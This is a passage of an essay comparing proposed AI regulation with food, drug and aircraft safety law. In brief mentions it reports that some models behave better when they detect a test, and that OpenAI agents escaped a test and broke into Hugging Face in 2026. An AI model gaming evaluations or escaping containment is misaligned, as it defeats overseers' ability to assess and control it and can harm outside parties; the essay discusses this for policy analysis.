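That method is hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. The food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make safe food for astronauts. Pillsbury chose to control the production process rather than rely on testing the finished food, because each test destroyed a packet and testing enough packets to be confident about a batch would have used up most of it.

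A company that cooks chicken for sandwiches starts by listing the hazards, such as salmonella. It then finds the points where it can control them, such as the oven, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum internal temperature of 74°C. Staff measure the temperature and follow steps set out in advance if a batch falls short. The company also checks from time to time that the system works, and it keeps records that an inspector can read.

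The Agriculture Department required HACCP in meat and poultry plants in 1996, three years after undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four children. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 then required most other food factories, which the FDA oversees, to write similar plans. Restaurants are exempt from the 2011 requirement, and an ordinary sandwich shop needs no written HACCP plan.

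SB 53's safety frameworks resemble HACCP plans but have much less force. In both, the company names the hazards, sets the limits and decides in advance how to respond. But a chicken processor can't choose 40°C as its cooking limit, because inspectors would ask for scientific support and there isn't any. No official in California can reject an AI developer's threshold, partly because nobody has an equivalent of chicken's 74°C for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

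Food factories also have stricter reporting duties. A factory that finds a reasonable probability that food it has shipped will cause serious illness or death must tell the FDA within 24 hours, whether or not anyone has fallen ill. Under SB 53, AI developers usually have longer to report, and they have to report some incidents only if someone is hurt.

Most food recalls are voluntary. Before 2011 the FDA could order one only for infant formula. The 2011 Act extended the power to nearly all the food it oversees, and the FDA first used it in 2018 against a supplement maker that had ignored its requests to recall products contaminated with salmonella. The Agriculture Department still can't order a recall of meat, but it can seize the product or withdraw its inspectors, and without them a plant can't legally operate. Recalling a model that customers use over the internet would be much easier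 than recalling meat, because the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, a recall is close to impossible.

The division of work between the two agencies produces some odd results. The Agriculture Department regulates factories that make packaged ham sandwiches with one slice of bread, and its inspectors visit every day that a factory operates. The FDA regulates factories that make them with two slices. By law it has to inspect high-risk food factories once every three years and others once every five, and it has often missed those targets. The computation thresholds in AI laws are also crude, but they have at least some connection with danger, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable.

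### The meat packers and the 1906 Act

The two agencies' separate duties go back to 30 June 1906, when President Theodore Roosevelt signed both the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act. Earlier that year Upton Sinclair had published *The Jungle*, a novel about immigrant workers in Chicago's filthy meatpacking plants. Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed much of what Sinclair described.

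The largest packers at first opposed federal inspection because of the cost and the scrutiny. They changed their minds as customers stopped trusting their products, because a government stamp could win that trust back. But they still objected to parts of Senator Albert Beveridge's bill, which would have charged packers a fee for each animal inspected and required a date on canned meat. Their allies in the House of Representatives removed both provisions, and taxpayers have paid for basic inspection ever since.

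This is better evidence of capture than most accusations offer, because it meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test. The packers' aims are on record, the clauses they disliked disappeared, and the change moved a cost from them to the public. The historian Gabriel Kolko went further in 1963, arguing that the big packers welcomed regulation because it was hardest on their small competitors, who had to meet the same sanitary standards with less money. The law still put inspectors into slaughterhouses that badly needed them, so Carpenter and Moss would probably call it weak capture.

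People who find it suspicious that an AI company supports a particular law should therefore check its clauses, especially who pays and which provisions were removed. Illinois will make developers bear the cost themselves, whereas in 1906 Congress had the government pay for meat inspection. The state laws also mostly spare small developers, while in Kolko's account the Meat Inspection Act did not spare small packers.

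### Ingredients that companies judge for themselves

The rules on additives are the part of food law that most resembles the way AI developers assess their models. Since 1958 a company that adds a substance to food has needed FDA review unless the substance is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. Congress had ingredients like vinegar and spices in mind, but a company can decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

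HHS, the department that includes the FDA, dates this freedom to 1958. *FDA's new additive list isn't a ban — and won't be checked* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the FDA policed the exemption for years, then began letting companies decide independently in 1997 because policing took too much time and money. Americans' food can contain an estimated 10,000 additives. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the FDA doesn't know how many of them depend on a company's own judgement, though a 2011 estimate put the figure at about 1,000.

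In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make companies report these decisions (*Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, 2026). The public can comment until 9 December. As Henderson explains, a company could still start selling the ingredient before it notified the FDA or while the FDA was considering the notice. The FDA would normally have 180 days to respond, with up to two extensions of 90 days. The rule would take effect 60 days after the FDA published the final version, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. Even if the FDA published the final rule on the day comments close, nobody would have to comply before August 2028.

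The proposal is weaker than some of the publicity implied. Acting FDA commissioner Kyle Diamantas said that only Congress could make reviews compulsory. Susan Mayne, who used to run the FDA's food programme, told Perrone that most of these ingredients would still go without a safety review. A financial analyst quoted in Just Food called the plan "relatively accommodative to the food industry". Brian Ronholm of Consumer Reports objected that the rule lacks real enforcement and wouldn't apply to chemicals already in food. He is only partly right about existing chemicals, because companies would have to identify them in a short filing, but would have to submit a full safety case only if the FDA asked for one.

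Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a serious legal challenge to the rule. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, wants the next Congress to require FDA review of every new food chemical, while a supplement makers' trade association wants a public registry that leaves the decision with companies (Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026)). New York's legislature passed its own disclosure bill, but Governor Hochul vetoed it on 20 November, arguing in part that food ingredients are traditionally a federal matter (Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State’s Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026)). She had signed the final RAISE Act eight months earlier, so she evidently doesn't apply that argument to frontier models.

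Disclosure law is now stricter for AI developers than for ingredient makers. A bakery supplier can legally put a new preservative into bread without telling anyone, but a frontier developer in California has to publish information about every model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers can redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, so the public won't see everything but will at least know that the product exists.

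Food law sets a stronger standard than SB 53. A company that calls an ingredient GRAS is supposed to have publicly available evidence and a consensus among qualified experts, and the FDA can later decide that the company was wrong. In 2015 the agency ruled that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, no longer qualified, and manufacturers had to remove them. The FDA acted slowly, since the evidence linking trans fat to heart disease was by then about 25 years old, but it had a legal test to apply, whereas SB 53 contains no test that a model could fail.

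Food companies say their internal reviews are as rigorous as the FDA's, and AI developers could plausibly say something similar, since they know their models better than any official does. But outsiders can't check such claims if the company chooses both the evidence and the pass mark. The FDA has listed substances, including caffeinated alcoholic drinks and the cannabis compound delta-8 THC, that it began to worry about only after companies were already selling them as safe.

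### Inspectors with the power to close

The slogan is right about what happens after the shop opens. City inspectors check more than 7,000 places that serve food, routinely, at unscheduled times and after complaints, according to the City of San Francisco's *Get restaurant health inspection results*. Anyone can look up the results in a public database. The shop must also display a coloured placard. According to the city's *Restaurant health inspection posters and what they mean*, green means the shop passed with at most one major violation, which it corrected during the visit. Yellow means two or more major violations, also corrected during the visit, and leads to another inspection. Red means the city has closed the shop because of a hazard that the owner can't fix right away.

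A frontier developer never has such a visit. Earlier Californian proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but the final law, SB 53, left both out, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. San Francisco can't easily fill the gap, because SB 53 overrides local laws on regulating frontier developers adopted after 1 January 2025, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex.

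There are decent reasons not to have a city health department inspect AI models. A restaurant inspector can find most of what matters in an hour or two with a thermometer and a torch. Testing a frontier model takes specialists weeks, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. These difficulties are a reason to give the job to a better-equipped agency, such as CAISI, with the legal power to require the tests.

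Inspectors can also close a sandwich shop much faster than anyone can stop an AI model under state law. An inspector who finds sewage on the kitchen floor can shut the shop that day, before any customer falls ill. California took about four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the state's Attorney General would have to persuade a judge to stop a dangerous model.

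## Medicines: approval before sale

A drug company, unlike a sandwich shop, must get FDA approval before it sells each new product, based on evidence that the company produces and pays for. Tegmark and others who ask for an "FDA for AI" want a similar requirement for frontier models.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company looks for a molecule that might treat a disease, then tests it in the laboratory and on animals. For each drug that the FDA approves, some 5,000 to 10,000 compounds drop out, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014). Before giving a promising compound to people, the company must send the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trials. Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process* explains that the company can't start recruiting until 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or until it has met all the FDA's requests.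 The FDA's first check comes years before any sale because the trials can hurt people.

Human trials usually run in three phases. The sizes and lengths below come from the FDA's *Step 3* and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British paper on what AI regulators could learn from the FDA.

| Phase | Volunteers | Length | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100, usually healthy | Several months | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? |
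| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Up to two years | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Does it work in a large group, and what less common harm does it do? |

In phase 3 the company normally assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, so that any large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug.

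Most drugs fail in trials, though estimates of how many vary. CenterWatch's *Major problems leading to phase 3 failures* reports that over one decade 59% of trials didn't get from phase 1 to phase 2, 35% stopped after phase 2, and 38% of phase 3 trials failed. At those rates, about one drug in six would pass all three phases. The FDA gives a lower success rate for phase 3, saying that only 25–30% of drugs move on from it. The industry's usual rule of thumb is that one in ten drugs entering human trials reaches the market.

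The company then applies for approval. By law it needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug does what the label says. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard, said in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* that reviewers typically analyse the data from scratch, so that the company's presentation doesn't sway them. The review normally takes six months to a year. The FDA also approves the label, which lists the diseases the drug treats, the dose and the warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company can't advertise those uses.

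Even a good phase 3 trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. After approval, companies must therefore report suspected side effects, and the FDA can search health records, require further studies, add warnings or withdraw the drug. This stage works much less well than approval. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later, according to a count cited in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024).

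### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

The 1906 Act let officials punish a company for mislabelling a drug, but it gave them no power to keep a dangerous one off the market. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It checked the taste and smell but not the toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

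In 1938 Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The requirement was still weak, because a company could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object within a set time, initially 60 days.

The German company Grünenthal started selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused missing or malformed limbs or other defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was too thin and kept sending back the application to sell the drug until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe. But the American company that had applied was meanwhile giving the pills to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use, which the law barely restricted.

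The 1962 amendments closed both gaps. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug, and human trials came under the FDA's control. Congress also made companies prove that a drug works, although the concern about thalidomide had been its safety. The loophole for trials would matter for AI too, because developers often give a new model to selected customers before its general release. A law modelled on the FDA's rules would have to decide whether that is a test or a sale.

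Medicines therefore followed the path Ball recommended for AI, with use first and standards later. This worked, but it caused terrible harm. As with Dickinson's elevators, though, each accident was limited in scale, so the country could learn from it.

### Time, money and the drug lag

Estimates of how long it takes to develop a drug depend on the starting point. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* puts the average at 8.5 years from early laboratory discovery to approval, while the US National Academies give 10 to 15 years. Human trials account for five to seven years of the total, according to Ken Getz of Tufts University, whom CenterWatch quotes. Getz put the direct cost of trials for a typical drug at several hundred million dollars. Widely quoted estimates of the full cost are higher, from about $1 billion to more than $2.5 billion, because they include the drugs that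 failed and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

The FDA's review takes less than a year of this. As Carpenter and Ezell note, the main cost of approval is the experiments that come before the decision. A sensible company would run some of those experiments anyway, but the FDA usually wants more evidence than the company would otherwise collect.

The economist Sam Peltzman began the best-known line of criticism in 1973. He found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. Others then found that some drugs reached Americans years after they reached Europeans, a delay that critics called the "drug lag".

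Peltzman's figures don't settle the matter, partly because a fall in the number of drugs is a loss only if the missing ones would have worked. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. The lag has since largely gone, and Kesselheim calls the FDA "the fastest drug regulator in the world". But patients can still die waiting for a good drug, and those deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a bad one.

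### The FDA's reforms of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the selected drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. Critics suspected that the vouchers favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance by cutting prices. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the scheme, though HHS says the scheme is continuing.

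Since the 1960s the FDA had generally asked for two large trials of a new drug, in case the first result was due to chance. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. In February 2026 Makary and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, also wrote in a medical journal that one trial would become the default, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). The change was smaller than it sounded, since about 60% of the first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had relied on a single study.

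Makary left in May. His temporary successor wrote that the FDA's policies are the ones in its guidance database, and a revised draft of the guidance doesn't explicitly make one trial the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026). On 1 December the FDA got another acting head, Sara Brenner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. Drug companies plan trials years ahead, so this back-and-forth is expensive for them. They do at least have a legal standard, "substantial evidence", that a commissioner can't change in a journal article.

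### Companies that pay for their own reviews

In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. AIDS patients protested outside its headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews so that it could hire more staff and meet deadlines. A full application now costs a company more than $4 million in fees.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites a 2022 estimate that industry fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, although that figure is closer to the share for its drug programme than for the whole agency. Every five years the FDA negotiates with the industry over how it will use the money, and it reports on whether it met its deadlines. The institute, a New York research group critical of the big technology companies, thinks this weakens the FDA and gives the industry leverage. It also points to the movement of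 people between the FDA and the industry. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, joined the board of the drug maker Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, this suggests capture but doesn't prove it. Companies wanted faster reviews and got them, but so did patients. The most worrying evidence is a 2008 study by Carpenter and two colleagues, which reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs, though the FDA disputed their data.

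The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory industry fees to keep an AI regulator independent, while the AI Now Institute thinks fees could undermine that independence. The FDA's experience suggests that negotiating fees with industry is a greater risk to independence than taking its money, so a levy set by Congress in law would be safer. There are also far fewer frontier developers than drug companies, so an AI regulator would depend more on each one for funding. If five funded it equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget.

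### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he wanted "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. At the same hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency that would license the most capable models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute worked out the idea in the most detail, using interviews with 20 experts. It modelled its proposal on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. Developers would have to notify a regulator before a large training run, document their data, and get the model approved before selling it, with audits by outsiders. Some high-risk uses, such as in medicine, would need a second approval. The proposal's central rule is that approval checks should come once a risk can be identified but before it can spread.

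Connor Dunlop, one of its two authors, told Hendrix (2023) in *An FDA for AI?* that he was mainly attracted to FDA-style approval because it puts the burden of proof on developers. Russell and Tegmark also want developers to carry that burden. By contrast, when a government institute such as AISI tests a model, the institute has to find the danger.

The AI Now Institute convened its own experts in 2023, and many of them concluded that AI did not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". They thought approval would work best for particular applications, such as a hiring tool, because a regulator can check whether the tool works. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list the possible harms in advance. The two institutes therefore disagree about where the main approval requirement should apply.

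AI Now thought the most useful thing to copy from the FDA was its effect on knowledge. Before companies had to run trials, nobody knew much about how drugs worked, and the companies had little reason to find out. The FDA made them produce the evidence, and a 2007 law requires the agency to publish the analysis behind its approvals. AI developers are in a similar position to drug companies before trials were required. SB 53 makes them describe the risk assessments they have done, but it doesn't tell them which experiments to run.

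AI Now also wanted regulators to ask for proof of benefits, which AI laws mostly ignore. Regulators can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because it keeps people alive, but without evidence of benefits they have nothing to weigh against the risks. Such proof is a lot to ask for a general-purpose model, though it might be reasonable for a chatbot sold as a therapist.

For a few weeks in 2026, requiring approval before an AI model's release looked close to becoming American policy. In May Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which new models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). But the order Trump signed in June was voluntary. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval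 in October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei prefers aviation regulation as the template.

### Where the analogy fits badly

Carpenter, who has studied the FDA for decades, and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. They examine whether the conditions that make the FDA's approval system work for drugs also apply to frontier models, and mostly find that those conditions don't yet hold. They take no position on whether the FDA's system is worth the cost.

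The first difficulty is defining the product. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. But customers can change what an AI model is able to do by retraining it on their own data or connecting it to new tools. Nobody has a good measure of which models are risky enough to need approval, and computation thresholds catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Carpenter and Ezell reply that researchers are working on models that resist harmful modification, and that the few companies able to afford the largest training runs are easy to identify. Those companies could become harder to identify if training gets cheaper.

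The harms from AI are also deeply uncertain. Regulators know that drugs often damage the liver, how to measure the damage, and how likely it is to kill. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this sort of risk from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell think that with AI, people can't even complete the list. They recommend gathering evidence in several ways, such as having experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, studying its internal workings and trying it in realistic settings. They concede that testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks ran stress tests, but none with a big enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

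Finally, an AI model can be dangerous before it is sold, and the danger can spread. A failed drug left on a shelf hurts nobody, but someone could steal an unreleased model and copy it. Approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent that, so the regulator might have to approve large training runs or the data centres that carry them out. Carpenter and Ezell think this is feasible, because such runs use so much computing power that cloud providers could spot them. The problem has become more pressing since they wrote, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The FDA addresses danger before sale by requiring companies to get permission before human trials. AI proposals that copy only the final approval leave out this earlier step, which is the one that would have applied to OpenAI's test.

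A dangerous model from a country with laxer rules could also harm Americans, which is less of a problem with medicines. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging here, because European regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA and moved towards its standards, rather than the FDA lowering its standards to match theirs.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the right conditions for an AI approval system may not exist yet but could develop. American drug law started in 1906 with inspection after sale, and regulators gained the power to block drugs before sale 32 years later. Light rules such as registration and incident reporting could teach AI regulators what they need to know to run an approval system. The weakness of this plan, as they admit, is that the worst AI disasters may be hard to recover from, leaving no chance to try again.

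### Three phases for a model that changes every month

Suppose a developer finishes a new version of its chatbot every month and has to put each one through the FDA's three phases of drug trials. If the phases took three months, a year and a year, which is quick, the January 2027 version would finish testing in April 2029 and still need review. By then the developer would have made 27 newer versions.

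Phase 1 has a reasonable equivalent for AI models. A small group of specialists would test the model in a sealed environment and raise the "dose" in steps, by giving it more tools, more time and eventually some internet access. This might take weeks instead of months. Unlike a drug, however, some models can detect a test and behave better during it.

In phase 2 the developer would have to say what the chatbot is for. If it chose writing software, tutoring and answering medical questions, each use would need its own trial participants and measure of success. Approval for one use would do little to limit what people used the chatbot for, because anyone who had it for tutoring could also ask it about pathogens. A drug's label works partly because doctors and pharmacists control patients' access to the drug.

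A phase 3 trial would be useful for common harms. If a developer randomly gave 3,000 people either the chatbot or no chatbot for a year, it could learn a good deal about bad medical advice or emotional dependence, but almost nothing about rare harms. If no one in the trial came to serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, which would be almost 100,000 people for a product with 100 million users. Someone planning a biological attack would also be unlikely to volunteer. A regulator worried about such an attack has to test directly whether the model can help make a weapon, which takes a few good experts rather than a large trial.

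The FDA has already dealt with the problem of monthly updates in medical software. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a developer can agree a plan with the FDA in advance that lists the changes it may make without a new approval, though a new use still needs approval. An AI regulator could similarly approve a base model together with a set of tests, and let the developer release any update that passed them the same day. The regulator would review an update again if it made the model score much higher on hacking or gave it a new kind of access.

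This would probably cut full reviews to a few a year, which seems manageable. But the plan depends on good tests. The developer of the institute's example, software that guides a robotic arm to a vein, can guess fairly well what an update might break, but the developer of a general-purpose model often can't.

### Delay, scope and concentrated power

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argues against FDA-style approval for AI in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. His main example is beta blockers, heart drugs that reached Americans years after Europeans, a delay that experts estimate led to thousands of deaths a year. He argues that officials are blamed for approving a bad drug but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. Chilson adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often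 released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

That comparison is unfair, because discovery and trials take up most of the 10 to 15 years. Under the plan Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July 2026, a standards body would review models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of sale, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Chilson's point about blame is better, and an AI regulator would probably feel the same pressure. But delayed AI models are more visible than delayed drugs. When Fable 5 went off the market, its customers noticed at once, and one sued.

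The beta blocker argument also depends on who bears the risk. The AIDS patients of 1988 wanted to take a chance with their own lives, and it is hard to justify refusing them. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients there never agreed to the risk. Delay can also lead to deaths, for instance by holding back a tool that would have found the hospital's security weaknesses first, so the regulator would have to weigh both risks. There are no numbers for either as good as those for heart drugs.

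Chilson also thinks that approval favours large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the wait. The Ada Lovelace Institute sees the same danger. Merlin Stein, who co-wrote its report, told Hendrix that one estimate put the cost of complying with the EU's rules at less than 2%, but he admitted that those rules are milder than the institute's proposal. Exempting smaller developers, as the American state laws do, would solve much of the problem. Large developers that publish their weights would be harder to protect, because they couldn't credibly promise to recall a model. Chilson's last objection is that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may be unconstitutional censorship. American courts haven't settled how far constitutional protection of speech covers such tools, and a rule about hacking ability would be easier to defend than one about what a chatbot may say.

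In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball doubts that one licensing body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology, and fears that the industry or its opponents would put political pressure on it. The first problem is smaller if the licence covers only a few severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which Ball himself wants the government to test models.

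Ball's worry about power is stronger, and the FDA's vouchers support it. If a commissioner can speed up a drug for a company that pleases the president, an AI commissioner could do the same for a frontier model, with more at stake. Ball thinks something like this already happened in June 2026. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that the supposedly voluntary testing order had become compulsory approval in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass. He expected every request to be refused until there was a standard.

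Ball's example is better evidence against approval without a standard than against approval itself. The government blocked two models although no law gave it the power to license them, so refusing to create that power didn't stop officials from using it. A statute could at least specify what evidence is enough and let a developer challenge a refusal in court, as a drug company can. Ball would rather have private organizations check developers' safety claims. That would spread the power more widely, but if developers pay those organizations, the checkers will be under the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers, without a law that defines what counts as proof.

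## Aircraft: certification, delegated checks and accident investigation

The FDA concentrates its powers on one decision about each drug. Aviation regulators license the design, the factory, each aircraft, the airline and the pilots, and separate investigators examine crashes. This is Amodei's preferred template for AI. Airline travel became extremely safe under these rules, but the same regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

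### From a design to a scheduled flight

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States first applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the FAA agree which rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. Even a prototype needs an experimental certificate to fly, and the company must do its test flights over open water or thinly populated land.

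A manufacturer needs further approval to make a major change to a certified design. Boeing has obtained this approval for every later version of the 737 by amending the original 1960s certificate rather than applying for a new one. It made nearly 1,000 test flights for the 737 MAX 10, the largest member of the MAX family, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

The FAA issues a production certificate when it accepts that a factory can build copies that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. The airline needs a certificate to carry passengers, and its pilots need licences, medical checks and a qualification for the type of aircraft they fly.

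FAA staff don't do all of this checking themselves. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside the manufacturer can make some of the findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays the members of its unit, which the FAA describes as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA".

### The one-in-a-billion target

The best-known numerical standard in aircraft certification is that a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA explains where the number came from in an appendix to its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

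British regulators worked it out in the 1960s for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, as opposed to causes like weather or pilot error. Severe accidents from system failures should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours. No engineer working on one part of the aircraft could check that total, so the regulators assumed that there were at most a hundred different system failures that could destroy an aircraft and gave each an equal share:

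10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The hundred was a guess. The European version of the guidance, which the training company Sassofia (2024) reproduces, admits that regulators assumed it "arbitrarily".

If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A failure exactly as likely as the limit allows would then have about a 9% chance of happening at least once. Less serious failures are allowed to be more frequent. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, can happen up to about once in ten million hours, and a "major" one, which makes the crew's job significantly harder, up to about once in 100,000.

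Aircraft must be designed so that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely it is, so engineers duplicate the important systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. That calculation doesn't hold if one burst pipe can disable both, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for single causes that could disable both systems.

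The FAA says these numbers are not targets for the accident rate and apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. It doesn't consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. For evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features instead of setting a probability, because too many things can lead to an evacuation. Complex software can have too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers may follow a strict development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

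### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit the 737 with larger, more efficient engines. They sat further forward and higher on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

The rule against catastrophic single failures should have stopped this. But Boeing's engineers classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" rather than catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognize it and respond within seconds. During testing, Boeing also let MCAS move the tail about four times as far each time it activated, and some FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. The FAA left approval of the flight-control safety assessment to Boeing's own unit.

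Boeing also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. It wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia set off MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its life. It reminded pilots what to do and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most of the world.

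More rules would probably not have prevented this, since the existing ones would have been strict enough if Boeing had classed the failure correctly. Boeing employed the people best placed to challenge its assumption about pilots. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later published, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

This looks partly like regulatory capture. Manufacturers had long wanted more delegation, and in October 2018 Congress gave them more of it. But the FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, so the 2018 law can't have caused the crashes. The FAA also had its own reason to delegate, because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than FAA staff did. An AI regulator would likewise understand a model less well than the company that developed it.

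### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including later changes to them. The FAA individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with them. The FAA's 2024 guidance, following an instruction in the Act, emphasizes that manufacturers should document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to a failure.

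The FAA kept delegating checks to manufacturers but became more willing to withdraw that power. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the larger 787 in 2022 (Airways). In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing the certificates on alternating weeks (FAA (2025)), and in July 2026 Boeing got the power back.

The FAA also used a sanction between a fine and a grounding. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts, and the agency limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and later to 47 (Deep Arrival, 2026). A cap like this gives a company a financial reason to improve for as long as it is in force, although Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024 anyway.

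The FAA approved the smallest version, the MAX 7, in August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October. The MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). It has an improved angle-of-attack system. Boeing must add this system to newly built 737s from October 2027, and airlines must add it to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

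### Amodei's proposal

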